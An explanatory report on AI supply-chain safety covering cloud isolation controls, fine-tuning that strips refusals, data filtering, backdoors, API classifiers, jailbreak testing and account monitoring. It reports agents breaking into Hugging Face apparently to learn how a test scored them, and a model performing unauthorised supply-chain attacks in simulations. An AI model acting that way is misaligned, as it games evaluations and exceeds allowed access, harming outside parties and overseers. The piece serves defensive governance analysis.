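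Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scoring them.

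Several of the controls described so far would not have applied. A rule that takes effect when a developer releases a model doesn't cover a test inside the company. A KYC check would only have confirmed that the user was OpenAI. Limits on the customer API don't cover the developer's own staff. A team measuring hacking ability may also have to switch off the model's usual refusals to get a meaningful result.

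Controls on the serving environment, meaning the machines and network on which a model runs, apply no matter who is using the model. An agent on a machine with no route to the internet can't reach Hugging Face. If a test needs some outside access, the operator can permit a short list of addresses and block the rest. It can also stop the test automatically when a machine tries to contact any other address. These controls work even if nobody understands the agent's reasons or recognises a request as harmful.

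OpenAI had meant its agents to be isolated. The incident is therefore good evidence that isolation is the control that matters in such a test, and that a developer shouldn't assume its isolation works. Someone other than the team that built the environment should try to break out of it before the real test begins. Outside monitoring also seems to be needed, since the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI identified the source.

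A cloud company could provide some of that monitoring when the developer rents machines from it. It can see unexpected traffic leaving a supposedly closed network without reading the contents, and it can disconnect the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes applying the same duties to companies that own their data centres, so that a developer couldn't avoid them by calling its use internal. There, an outside auditor or a separate team within the company would have to do the checking.

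Ansari cites an analysis finding that the EU's AI Act covers systems a company uses only internally, with narrow exceptions, but he considers it unclear how those obligations would work in practice while a model is running. A useful minimum would be a log of which models run on which machines, network access that is off by default, a stop switch controlled by people outside the test team, and prompt notice to anyone the test has affected.

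### Customers' trade secrets

Cloud customers have reason to worry about monitoring, even if nobody reads their code. A competitor could use the size and timing of a training run to work out when a developer's next model is coming. *Governing Through the Cloud* accepts that some technical data about a job may reveal details of the customer's work. It proposes collecting only what a rule requires and using occasional spot checks for less risky activities. It also argues that privacy law is a smaller obstacle than it would be for ordinary users, because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals, and these customers are large companies.

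This is a reasonable answer for chip-hours and power use, but a weaker one for questions that require access to the job itself, such as whether a developer trained on dangerous biological data. A trusted execution environment might eventually let a customer prove the answer without disclosing the data, but it can also prevent a host from seeing the requests a model receives. A host that wanted both confidentiality and screening would have to run its safeguard classifier inside the protected environment and prove that it was there.

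### Cloud companies with a stake in the model

A cloud company may be a poor supervisor of a business it partly owns. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and *Governing Through the Cloud* notes Anthropic's ties to both AWS and Google. If AWS suspended Anthropic over a suspicious training run, it would lose revenue from a major customer and damage its parent company's investment. Google has a more direct conflict of interest when it trains Gemini on its own machines, because it is both the provider and the customer.

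This objection is much stronger against duties that require judgment than against mechanical ones. A provider with a conflict of interest can still record chip-hours, and an inspector can check the records against electricity use and chip purchases. Deciding whether a customer's explanation is convincing leaves more room for favouritism. If a cloud company has a large stake in a developer, a regulator could therefore have the company keep the records and have someone else assess the explanations.

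The conflict could also harm competitors. A cloud company that learned when a rival would start its next training run could use that information in its own planning. US and UK competition authorities were already examining these partnerships when the paper appeared. The paper predicts that its proposals would have little effect on competition because they would apply only to very large workloads, but those are the workloads the developers compete on.

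### Small hosts abroad

*Governing Through the Cloud* acknowledges that developers may move to countries with weaker rules unless several governments adopt similar ones. Moving is difficult for the largest training runs because few data centres have enough chips. A strict rule in the main countries that host those data centres could therefore cover most of these runs.

Moving is much easier for someone who only wants to run an open-weight model on a small foreign host. Ansari describes networks such as Petals that even divide a single request among computers in different countries. Each computer's operator handles only a fragment of the request, so a national rule about where inference may take place is hard to apply.

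Countries without large training clusters still have a reason to regulate small hosts. Ansari argues that in much of the world, governments have effective influence only at the stage where models are run. They can't decide how a foreign company trains its model, but they can set conditions for hosts that serve their hospitals and banks.

### Who can use the off-switch

The risk that officials will misuse a power over cloud access grows as customers depend more on their hosts, because a hospital that has built its patient service around one host may have no alternative on the day it loses access.

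A host that runs the model can often do something less drastic. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of restriction: blocking particular users, limiting how often they can use the model, removing or filtering some of its abilities, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting it down. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, criminals and political groups misuse agents after a developer raises its limit on requests. The developer lowers the limit again but exempts approved customers such as emergency services, and helps other safety-critical customers switch to a backup. The paper recommends writing such measures into contracts beforehand so that customers know what may happen. The scheme doesn't work for open-weight models.

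A company that only rents out computing capacity has fewer choices than a host that runs the model. It can reduce the number of chips a customer can use, stop a job or close the account, but *Governing Through the Cloud* finds that it can't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Suppose one of a software firm's 200,000 users tries to use the firm's AI model to break into a payroll server. A host that runs the model can refuse the request, but a company that only rents machines to the firm can stop the user only by cutting off all 200,000. Unless the danger is serious and immediate, the rental company should send the complaint to the firm and give the firm time to act. If a government orders the disconnection, the order should include the reasons for it and expire unless a court or regulator renews it.

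## Does safety built into a base model survive when others reuse it?

A host's controls apply only on its own machines, while a change to the model is carried in every copy of the weights. In principle, a base-model developer could therefore protect every product built on its model with a single successful change before release.

The developer can first remove documents about a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. Later, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests by showing it good answers to them and rewarding the answers that people prefer. A model trained this way still has the dangerous knowledge but declines to use it. The developer can also use hardening, which tries to make safeguards difficult to remove. One hardening method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Finally, the developer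 can test what the model knows and refuses before deciding whether to release it.

### How models descend from one another

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to see how far a single fix could spread. People who upload a model can state which model it came from, and the researchers used these statements to draw family trees of models. A child may be a fine-tuned version of its parent, a compressed copy, an adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies the original) or a merger of several models.

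IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has a family of 147 models spanning five generations. The original has 18 direct children, of which five are fine-tuned and 13 compressed. Only two of the 18 have children of their own, and both are fine-tuned. A compressed copy has nearly the same weights as its parent, so it should keep most of the parent's behaviour. Fine-tuning changes behaviour more, and other developers tend to build on fine-tuned models rather than compressed ones. Long chains are still a small part of total use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models adapted two or more times.

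A licence can also be a safety control. Google's licence for its Gemma models prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the agreement. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent models and models derived from them, and found that 15% of the pairs differed. Most changes loosened the terms. People who adapted Gemma models and changed the licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions on use. Listing a new licence doesn't necessarily cancel the original terms, but a company that reads only the new licence won't know about them.

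*Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models whose licences include acceptable-use policies are taking a growing share of downloads from models with open-use licences. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but both can be true if the developers of popular models are adding restrictions while many of the people who adapt those models drop them.

Model cards, which describe a model's uses, tests and risks, also tend to get shorter when models are reused. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". A short card may be adequate if it links to a good one for the parent. The study relied on what uploaders declared and didn't test how any of the models behaved.

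### Explanations that get worse along the chain

Even with accurate documentation at every step, the last company in the chain might not understand its product. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) show this in *AI Supply Chains* with the example of a hiring tool that uses other companies' models to process applications.

Suppose the tool rejects an applicant, who asks why. A common way to explain a score is to change the inputs slightly, see how the score changes, and fit a straight-line formula to the results. The formula might show that another year of experience adds two points. Doing this for the whole chain can take hundreds or thousands of queries to each supplier's model, which is expensive. The hiring company may instead use the chain rule from calculus to combine its own explanation with those its suppliers provide.

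Each explanation contains some error, and combining them compounds it. Hopkins and colleagues proved that in a chain of *d* models, under certain assumptions, the expected squared error of the combined explanation is at most

*a*ᵈ⁻¹*E* + *b*(1 + *a* + … + *a*ᵈ⁻²),

where *E* is the expected squared error at the furthest upstream model, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the models and on the errors each company adds. With invented values of *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *E* = 1, the limit is 3 for two models and 31 for five. The growth is exponential only if *a* is greater than 1. The formula is an upper limit, but the paper shows that the limit is tight, so no better general guarantee is available under the same assumptions.

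The researchers then simulated chains of small neural networks, running 50 trials and comparing explanations for 100 inputs in each. As chains became longer, or each model drew on more suppliers, the combined explanation differed more in direction from the one a company with access to the entire chain would have produced. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more to reverse the decision. The data were artificial, so the simulation doesn't show how large the problem is in real hiring tools.

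A law that requires explanations would therefore have to limit the length of the chain or demand more accurate explanations from upstream suppliers as the chain grows. The theorem doesn't cover other safety information, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. Such figures can also mislead, because they describe the base model rather than the fine-tuned version.

### A fairness rule that downstream developers can undo

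In their second case study, Hopkins and colleagues built a constraint into a base model and looked for its effects downstream. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. In the pictures, water birds appear more often against water, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background instead of the bird. The researchers treated the background as if it were a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and penalised the base model for treating the two backgrounds differently.

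They tried three definitions of fairness and a range of penalties, from none to very strong. They then fine-tuned each base model on new pictures with a second fairness penalty, which might use a different definition. The fine-tuned models didn't necessarily inherit the base model's fairness constraint, and the paper's mathematical analysis shows that fine-tuning can reverse it.

Still, the stronger the upstream constraint was, the more accuracy downstream developers had to give up for a given level of fairness. The upstream choice affected this trade-off more than the downstream developers' choice of fairness rule. According to the analysis, a developer that undoes the upstream constraint may also find it harder to meet a different constraint of its own.

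This result weakens the case for fixing a problem once, upstream, because the protection can disappear while some of its drawbacks remain. Hopkins and colleagues don't conclude that developers should avoid fairness rules, since any upstream choice, including doing nothing, can restrict the companies that build on the model. The experiment may overstate how long such effects last because it fine-tuned only the final layer of each network. Retraining the whole network could have removed more of the upstream constraint's influence.

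### Refusals are easy to remove

Language models' refusals are easily lost when others reuse the models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an early experiment by Lermen and Rogers-Smith on Mixtral and on Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, which had up to 70 billion weights. The original models refused all the unsafe instructions in the test. After cheap fine-tuning on harmful examples, they refused about 1%.

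In the broadest recent test, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of modification to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, trying 40 configurations of each kind on each model. They scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They counted only modified models that lost no more than 10% of their score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, because a model that agrees to everything but can no longer answer well isn't much of a threat.

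All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one modification. The score measures willingness to answer, so a high score doesn't prove that the answers would help anyone do harm. Five of the models were versions of the same Llama 3 model that other researchers had hardened against this kind of attack. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on hardening often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training (a step is one adjustment of the weights), while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

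An attacker who wants to remove the refusals will therefore probably succeed. For the supply chain, though, accidental damage may matter more, because many companies fine-tune models and few intend to make them dangerous. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model lost some of its safety training after fine-tuning on primary-school maths problems. A company building a homework tutor could weaken its model's safety training in the same way without noticing, because its tests would be about maths.

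The size of the loss varies a great deal:

| Experiment | Harmless training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard classifiers, in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) | General instructions | Successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1% |
| Three audio models, in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) | Recordings selected for their similarity to harmful ones | Successful attacks rose from under 10% to as much as 87% |

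The 87% is the worst case from deliberately selected data, so a typical company should expect a smaller change. The first experiment is worrying because it suggests that a company may also weaken its safeguard classifier by adapting it to its own business.

In the audio experiment, fine-tuning suppressed refusals but left the models' ability to detect harmful requests intact. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations from earlier research, and this result fits one of them, that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A model that has learned to begin with an apology will usually go on to refuse, but one that has since learned to begin every answer helpfully may go on to answer the harmful request. Other research in the same review finds that refusals depend on a small portion of the weights, which later training can easily disturb.

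### Missing knowledge lasts longer

Filtering training data should be more durable, because fine-tuning can't uncover knowledge the model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They removed material related to biological threats from some of the training sets and left one set unfiltered.

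Their filter first searched each document for a list of suspect terms. Documents with two or more went to a classifier that judged whether the content was about the unwanted subject. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance.

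They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. Filtering was therefore the only one of these safeguards that withstood this ordinary kind of reuse.

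Filtering has two large gaps. A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the models resisted an attacker who combined retraining with supplied documents. Filtering also seems to work poorly against tendencies such as producing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a fact about a virus comes from a small number of documents, while a model can be abusive without any precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering works better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

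### Ten thousand steps for less than $100

An attack that takes many training steps can still be cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that one of the 10,000-step attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would use about $50 of rented computing. They treat this as the cost of reversing the safeguard, but O'Brien and colleagues found that their models still resisted the attack after 10,000 steps, so fully reversing it might cost more.

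In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, with and without virus proteins in the training data. Protein models learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

Filtering mainly affected predictions about viral proteins, and it had more effect on larger models. As the unfiltered models grew from the smallest size to the largest, they got much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much on those proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also found that filtering had more effect on larger models, in tests of language models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

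But retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, and even for the largest model this cost less than $80 in computing. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic. They expect that a developer could add filtered knowledge back fairly efficiently, while an adversary would find it expensive.

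Some of the disagreement is about how hard it is to get training data. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues think getting good training material may be an attacker's main obstacle. Protein sequences are mostly public, so data is a much smaller obstacle for models trained on them. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding and preparing the data. They measured performance on viral proteins but did not establish how much it would help someone cause harm, and they trained each model only once.

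Filtering therefore looks most durable where the removed material is hard to find elsewhere. In one of the mid-sized protein models, removing some viral families from the training data mostly affected predictions about those families, which suggests that a model can't easily work out what was removed from related data. Restricting access to the most dangerous datasets could make the filter last longer.

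### What filtering takes away

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on tests of general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense. This is encouraging, but their strictest filter removed over 8% of documents. In the final phase of training it removed 9.4%, nearly twice the 5% removed by the version with the classifier. The tests were standard, and the researchers acknowledge that removing so much text could affect a model in ways they didn't measure.

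If filtering works as intended, every product built on the model will be bad at the filtered subject, including products for hospitals and public laboratories. People who need that subject for good reasons, such as vaccine researchers, are the most likely to notice. A developer that keeps control of its model could let approved users connect it to a specialised library, because a filtered model can still use documents it receives. Maiwald and colleagues describe another technique, which confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part from the general version and keep it in one for trusted users.

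Filtering training data works poorly for subjects that overlap heavily with ordinary work. A model that knew nothing useful to a payroll thief would probably also be bad at programming and security testing. Filtering mistakes are also slow to correct. A developer can adjust a model's refusals with a little more training, but if it finds a gap in its filter after training, it has to start again or fall back on weaker methods.

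### Flaws can travel too

A developer can pass on mistakes as easily as protections. Someone may have poisoned the training data by planting examples to produce a behaviour they wanted. This may be a backdoor, which appears only when a request contains a particular trigger.

A backdoor will probably last through ordinary fine-tuning even though refusals don't. Fine-tuning rewards helpful answers, which directly discourages refusing, but a company that doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it in its training data or tests. Fine-tuning might still weaken a backdoor by accident, but nobody could rely on that.

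Fine-tuning on one subject can also introduce flaws that affect a model's behavior elsewhere. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning two models on medical advice, with the share of subtly harmful advice ranging from none to all. The harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, and it changed them far more than correct advice did. A buyer who checked only the medical answers would miss much of these changes.

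*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which one model passed behavioural traits to another through training data that seemed unrelated to those traits. If this happens in commercial models, screening the data for harmful text wouldn't be enough, because the text would look harmless. These experiments are better evidence of how flaws enter a model than of how many generations of models they last.

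Fixing a flaw inherited from a base model is harder than fixing one in a software package. When the maintainers of a package like LiteLLM publish a corrected version, developers whose programs depend on it can install the update. A fine-tuned model has its own copy of the weights, so a correction to the base model doesn't reach it. Someone has to recognize that the flaw came from the base model, then fine-tune the corrected version. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup, because it is difficult to tell from the finished model what each one contributed.

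### What a company can count on when it adapts a model

| Property of the base model | After harmless fine-tuning | After a deliberate attempt to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned refusals | Weaker, by an amount that is hard to predict | Mostly gone |
| Hardening added after training | Circuit breaking failed quickly in O'Brien and colleagues' test | Usually gone within several hundred steps |
| Missing knowledge | Still missing in O'Brien and colleagues' test | Can return, if the attacker has the right data |
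| Hidden flaws | Probably still there | Removable, if someone knows what to look for |

The second row matters to anyone who pays extra for a hardened model, because the buyer's own fine-tuning may undo the hardening. The third row has an exception. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered protein model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, and its predictions about viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

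Base-model developers therefore have good reason to put knowledge controls into the model and to test them before release by trying to retrain the model. They can't guarantee refusals in versions they have never seen, but the company that fine-tunes the model can test the new version.

That company often lacks a full account of how the model was trained. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which studies small adapted models from Hugging Face, describes organisations that must decide whether to deploy, block or repair a model without one. A single test may not be enough to decide. *SafeTune* (2026), a library of tools for checking and repairing fine-tuned models, treats any single safety benchmark as an unreliable summary and uses several. A base-model developer could help by publishing its refusal tests with the weights. A software firm that adapts the model for a hospital could then run the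 same tests before and after fine-tuning and report the change in results in the model card.

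## What can a developer control when its model is reached through an API?

A developer that keeps its weights and sells access through an API can put checks around the model, change them within hours and apply different ones to different customers. It also doesn't depend on refusals surviving in other people's copies of the model. When the security tester and the thief ask about the payroll server, each request goes through an account check, a screen for harmful content and the model itself, followed by a screen on the answer. The developer may then keep a record for later review.

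### Who is asking

At first, an account may show the developer little more than an email address and a payment card. The tester could write in the prompt that the company hired him, but the thief could write the same thing, and the model can't check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Developers therefore check users' claims outside the conversation and record the result as an access tier, a set of permissions attached to the account.

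Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and hacking. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for people and organisations it has vetted. At launch, it offered the relaxed biology safeguards through a verification programme and planned to do the same for cybersecurity. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations could get Mythos 5.1.

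The two versions differ greatly in what they will do. With its safeguards off, the model wrote working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in 245 of 250 trials against part of an old version of Firefox, without the browser's other defences. On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is no more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8. If the classifiers flag a harmless request by mistake, the customer still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

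Anthropic also sells the stronger model's abilities in a narrower form. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a company's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it without direct access to the model.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction for GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the general version will review and patch code but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real.

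Verified defenders can apply for a tier called Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On tasks that imitate an attack to test a company's defences, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, so the tier doesn't switch off every safeguard.

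OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter setting, which it turns on for accounts that look risky. In this setting, Astra refuses most requests that have both honest and harmful uses. Someone could try to get around the tiers by stealing a trusted account, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

### From the request to the answer

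Most requests have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, so a developer can save money by screening in two stages. OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to find messages about biology or cybersecurity. A slower model then checks these against a detailed list of what OpenAI prohibits and blocks the high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's internal calculations and pauses an answer if patterns in them suggest that harmful text is coming. A separate check then determines whether the answer can continue.

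The model's own refusals are another safeguard, and how well they work depends partly on the product. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its classifiers on harmful requests in seven languages. It judged 5.33% of the responses harmful through the bare API, but only 0.47% in its own chat product, which adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text). Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 0.34%. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly, counting some answers that discouraged drug use as failures because they included practical details. A software firm that builds on the API writes its own system prompt, so it should include safety instructions and test them.

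OpenAI also tested Astra's refusals without the other safeguards, using prompts written by attacking models. Astra resisted 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because the prompts were written to get past earlier models. However, OpenAI took half of them from an attacking model it had not used in Astra's training.

### What a safeguard classifier costs

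Good screening once required much more computing. An early version described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used 23.7% more computing than the model alone and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computing needed. Its classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

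Earlier systems screened the request and the answer separately, but a harmful answer can look innocent without the request. The researchers replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then follows the answer as the model writes it. This was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. They then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it.

In the final version, the cheap stage is a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the model has already calculated while writing. The researchers trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't set it off. If its score is high enough, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

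final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In a month of ordinary traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of queries to the second stage for closer inspection, and the whole system flagged and refused 0.05%. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so at most 0.05% of queries were wrongly refused.

| Version | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious breaks found | Attack attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
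|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious break is an attack that gets usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The 2025 version added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, while the newest version adds less than 1%.

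The reduction in computing is much better established than the gain in security. Testers found one serious break in 198,000 attempts, compared with the 3.7 expected at the previous generation's rate. But even if the new system were no better, they would find one or fewer by chance about 12% of the time. Some evidence also suggests that the two stages miss different attacks. On a set of earlier attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

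These refusal rates don't carry over to hacking, which overlaps much more with ordinary work. Anthropic lets all Fable 5.1 users look for flaws in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. The rule is imperfect because some honest researchers need to examine compiled programs and anyone, including attackers, can read open-source code. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1 still blocks some harmless work, less often than Fable 5 did at launch but more often than Opus 5.

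Biology has the same tradeoff. SecureBio, an outside testing group, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio chose these requests as a test, so an ordinary customer wouldn't see refusals nearly that often, though a laboratory that works on viruses might.

### How long the safeguards hold out

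The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeatedly tried to get past developers' safeguards. It looks especially for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without a new trick for each one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, found that AISI could bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. The time it needed to do so had risen about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

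Later tests were less encouraging. In February 2026, AISI announced that it had an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI then needed only six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that preceded Astra. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

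The outside tests of Fable 5.1 and Astra found fewer problems. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for hacking. Another firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to make 200 harmful or borderline requests and got useful information for two. OpenAI had four firms test Astra's safeguards, and they found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks, which the company says it has since addressed.

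These results suggest progress, but the developers chose the testers, set the criteria and published the results. AISI is more independent, so a new AISI attempt against either model would be better evidence than another contracted test.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may therefore get worse help than an approved customer would, though the loss varies enough that some attackers could avoid most of it.

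### Reviewing an account's history

Developers also look for patterns across an account's requests. When an account crosses one of OpenAI's risk thresholds, automated systems, and in some cases a person, review it more closely. OpenAI may then add monitoring, apply stricter refusals, suggest that the customer apply for trusted access, restrict some abilities, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool because some of the people it flags are doing valuable defensive work.

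Checks on customers don't help when the model itself exceeds its instructions. AISI reported in September 2026 that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI now monitors Astra's reasoning and actions while the model uses tools, and can pause or end a conversation if it detects a serious problem. The monitoring runs while the agent works, so the agent may do damage before the system stops it.

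Coverage also depends on how a customer connects. OpenAI doesn't use this monitor on its older Chat Completions interface, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. On the newer interface, some customers send each request separately, with nothing linking it to the previous one. OpenAI still monitors these requests, but it can't combine them into a full history or pause the conversation automatically.

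A developer also has to make sure the safeguards are on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* claims, based on tests run after the July attack on Hugging Face, that the safeguards in OpenAI's public products at the time would have prevented it. That is OpenAI's own judgment, but it is consistent with the attack having come from an internal test.

### What providers have caught

Developers publish reports on some of the misuse they find. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers had described the work as defensive testing and divided it into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks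 since February 2024.

These cases show that account review can find serious attackers whom the checks on individual requests missed, but not what share of them it finds. If a provider bans twice as many accounts next year, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether misuse grew or detection improved.

A provider could estimate how often its review team catches attackers by hiring testers to attack the live service from ordinary-looking accounts without telling the team. If the team caught 60 of 100 planted attackers, the provider would have a rough detection rate for attacks of that kind, but not for methods the testers hadn't thought of.

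### Jobs in pieces and customers behind customers

Anthropic's classifiers flagged essentially every harmful example in its own test set, but Trajectory Labs still got some help from Fable 5.1 by splitting an attack into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as requests to explain a type of flaw or write a small general-purpose tool. The testers ran ten sessions and never told Fable 5.1 the overall objective. Four of the ten sessions produced a working exploit, but only because a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

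The testers were reproducing attacks on publicly documented flaws, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. The added danger in these cases was therefore probably small. The method still makes monitoring harder, because when someone uses two providers, each sees only part of the evidence. Providers could warn one another about accounts they have banned for attempted attacks, but they would have to share customers' information and give people who were banned by mistake a way to appeal.

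Resale creates a similar gap. Suppose an aggregator like OpenRouter sends requests from 50,000 people through a single account. The developer can't tell whether fifty suspicious questions came from one person or fifty, and suspending the account would cut off everyone. To be able to act against a single end user, OpenAI lets API customers attach a safety identifier to each request. This works only if the aggregator supplies the identifier and always uses the same one for the same person.

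It is often unclear who should monitor these users. The developer may expect the aggregator to know its own customers, while the aggregator may rely on the developer's classifiers. If a cloud company sits between them, all three may have policies while none reviews a user's whole history. Their contract should therefore specify which company reviews accounts and how quickly it must respond to a warning.

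Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. The provider's classifiers can still block a request as it arrives, but its investigators can't read earlier conversations. OpenAI says its privacy commitments sometimes prevent it from explaining in detail why its monitor stopped a conversation.

These contracts protect information that customers have good reason to keep private, such as patients' records or unfixed flaws. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs doesn't. As a compromise, the provider could delete the text but keep a count of how often each account set off a classifier. It could then spot a persistent attacker without archiving everyone's conversations, but it would have little evidence to help it correct a mistake.

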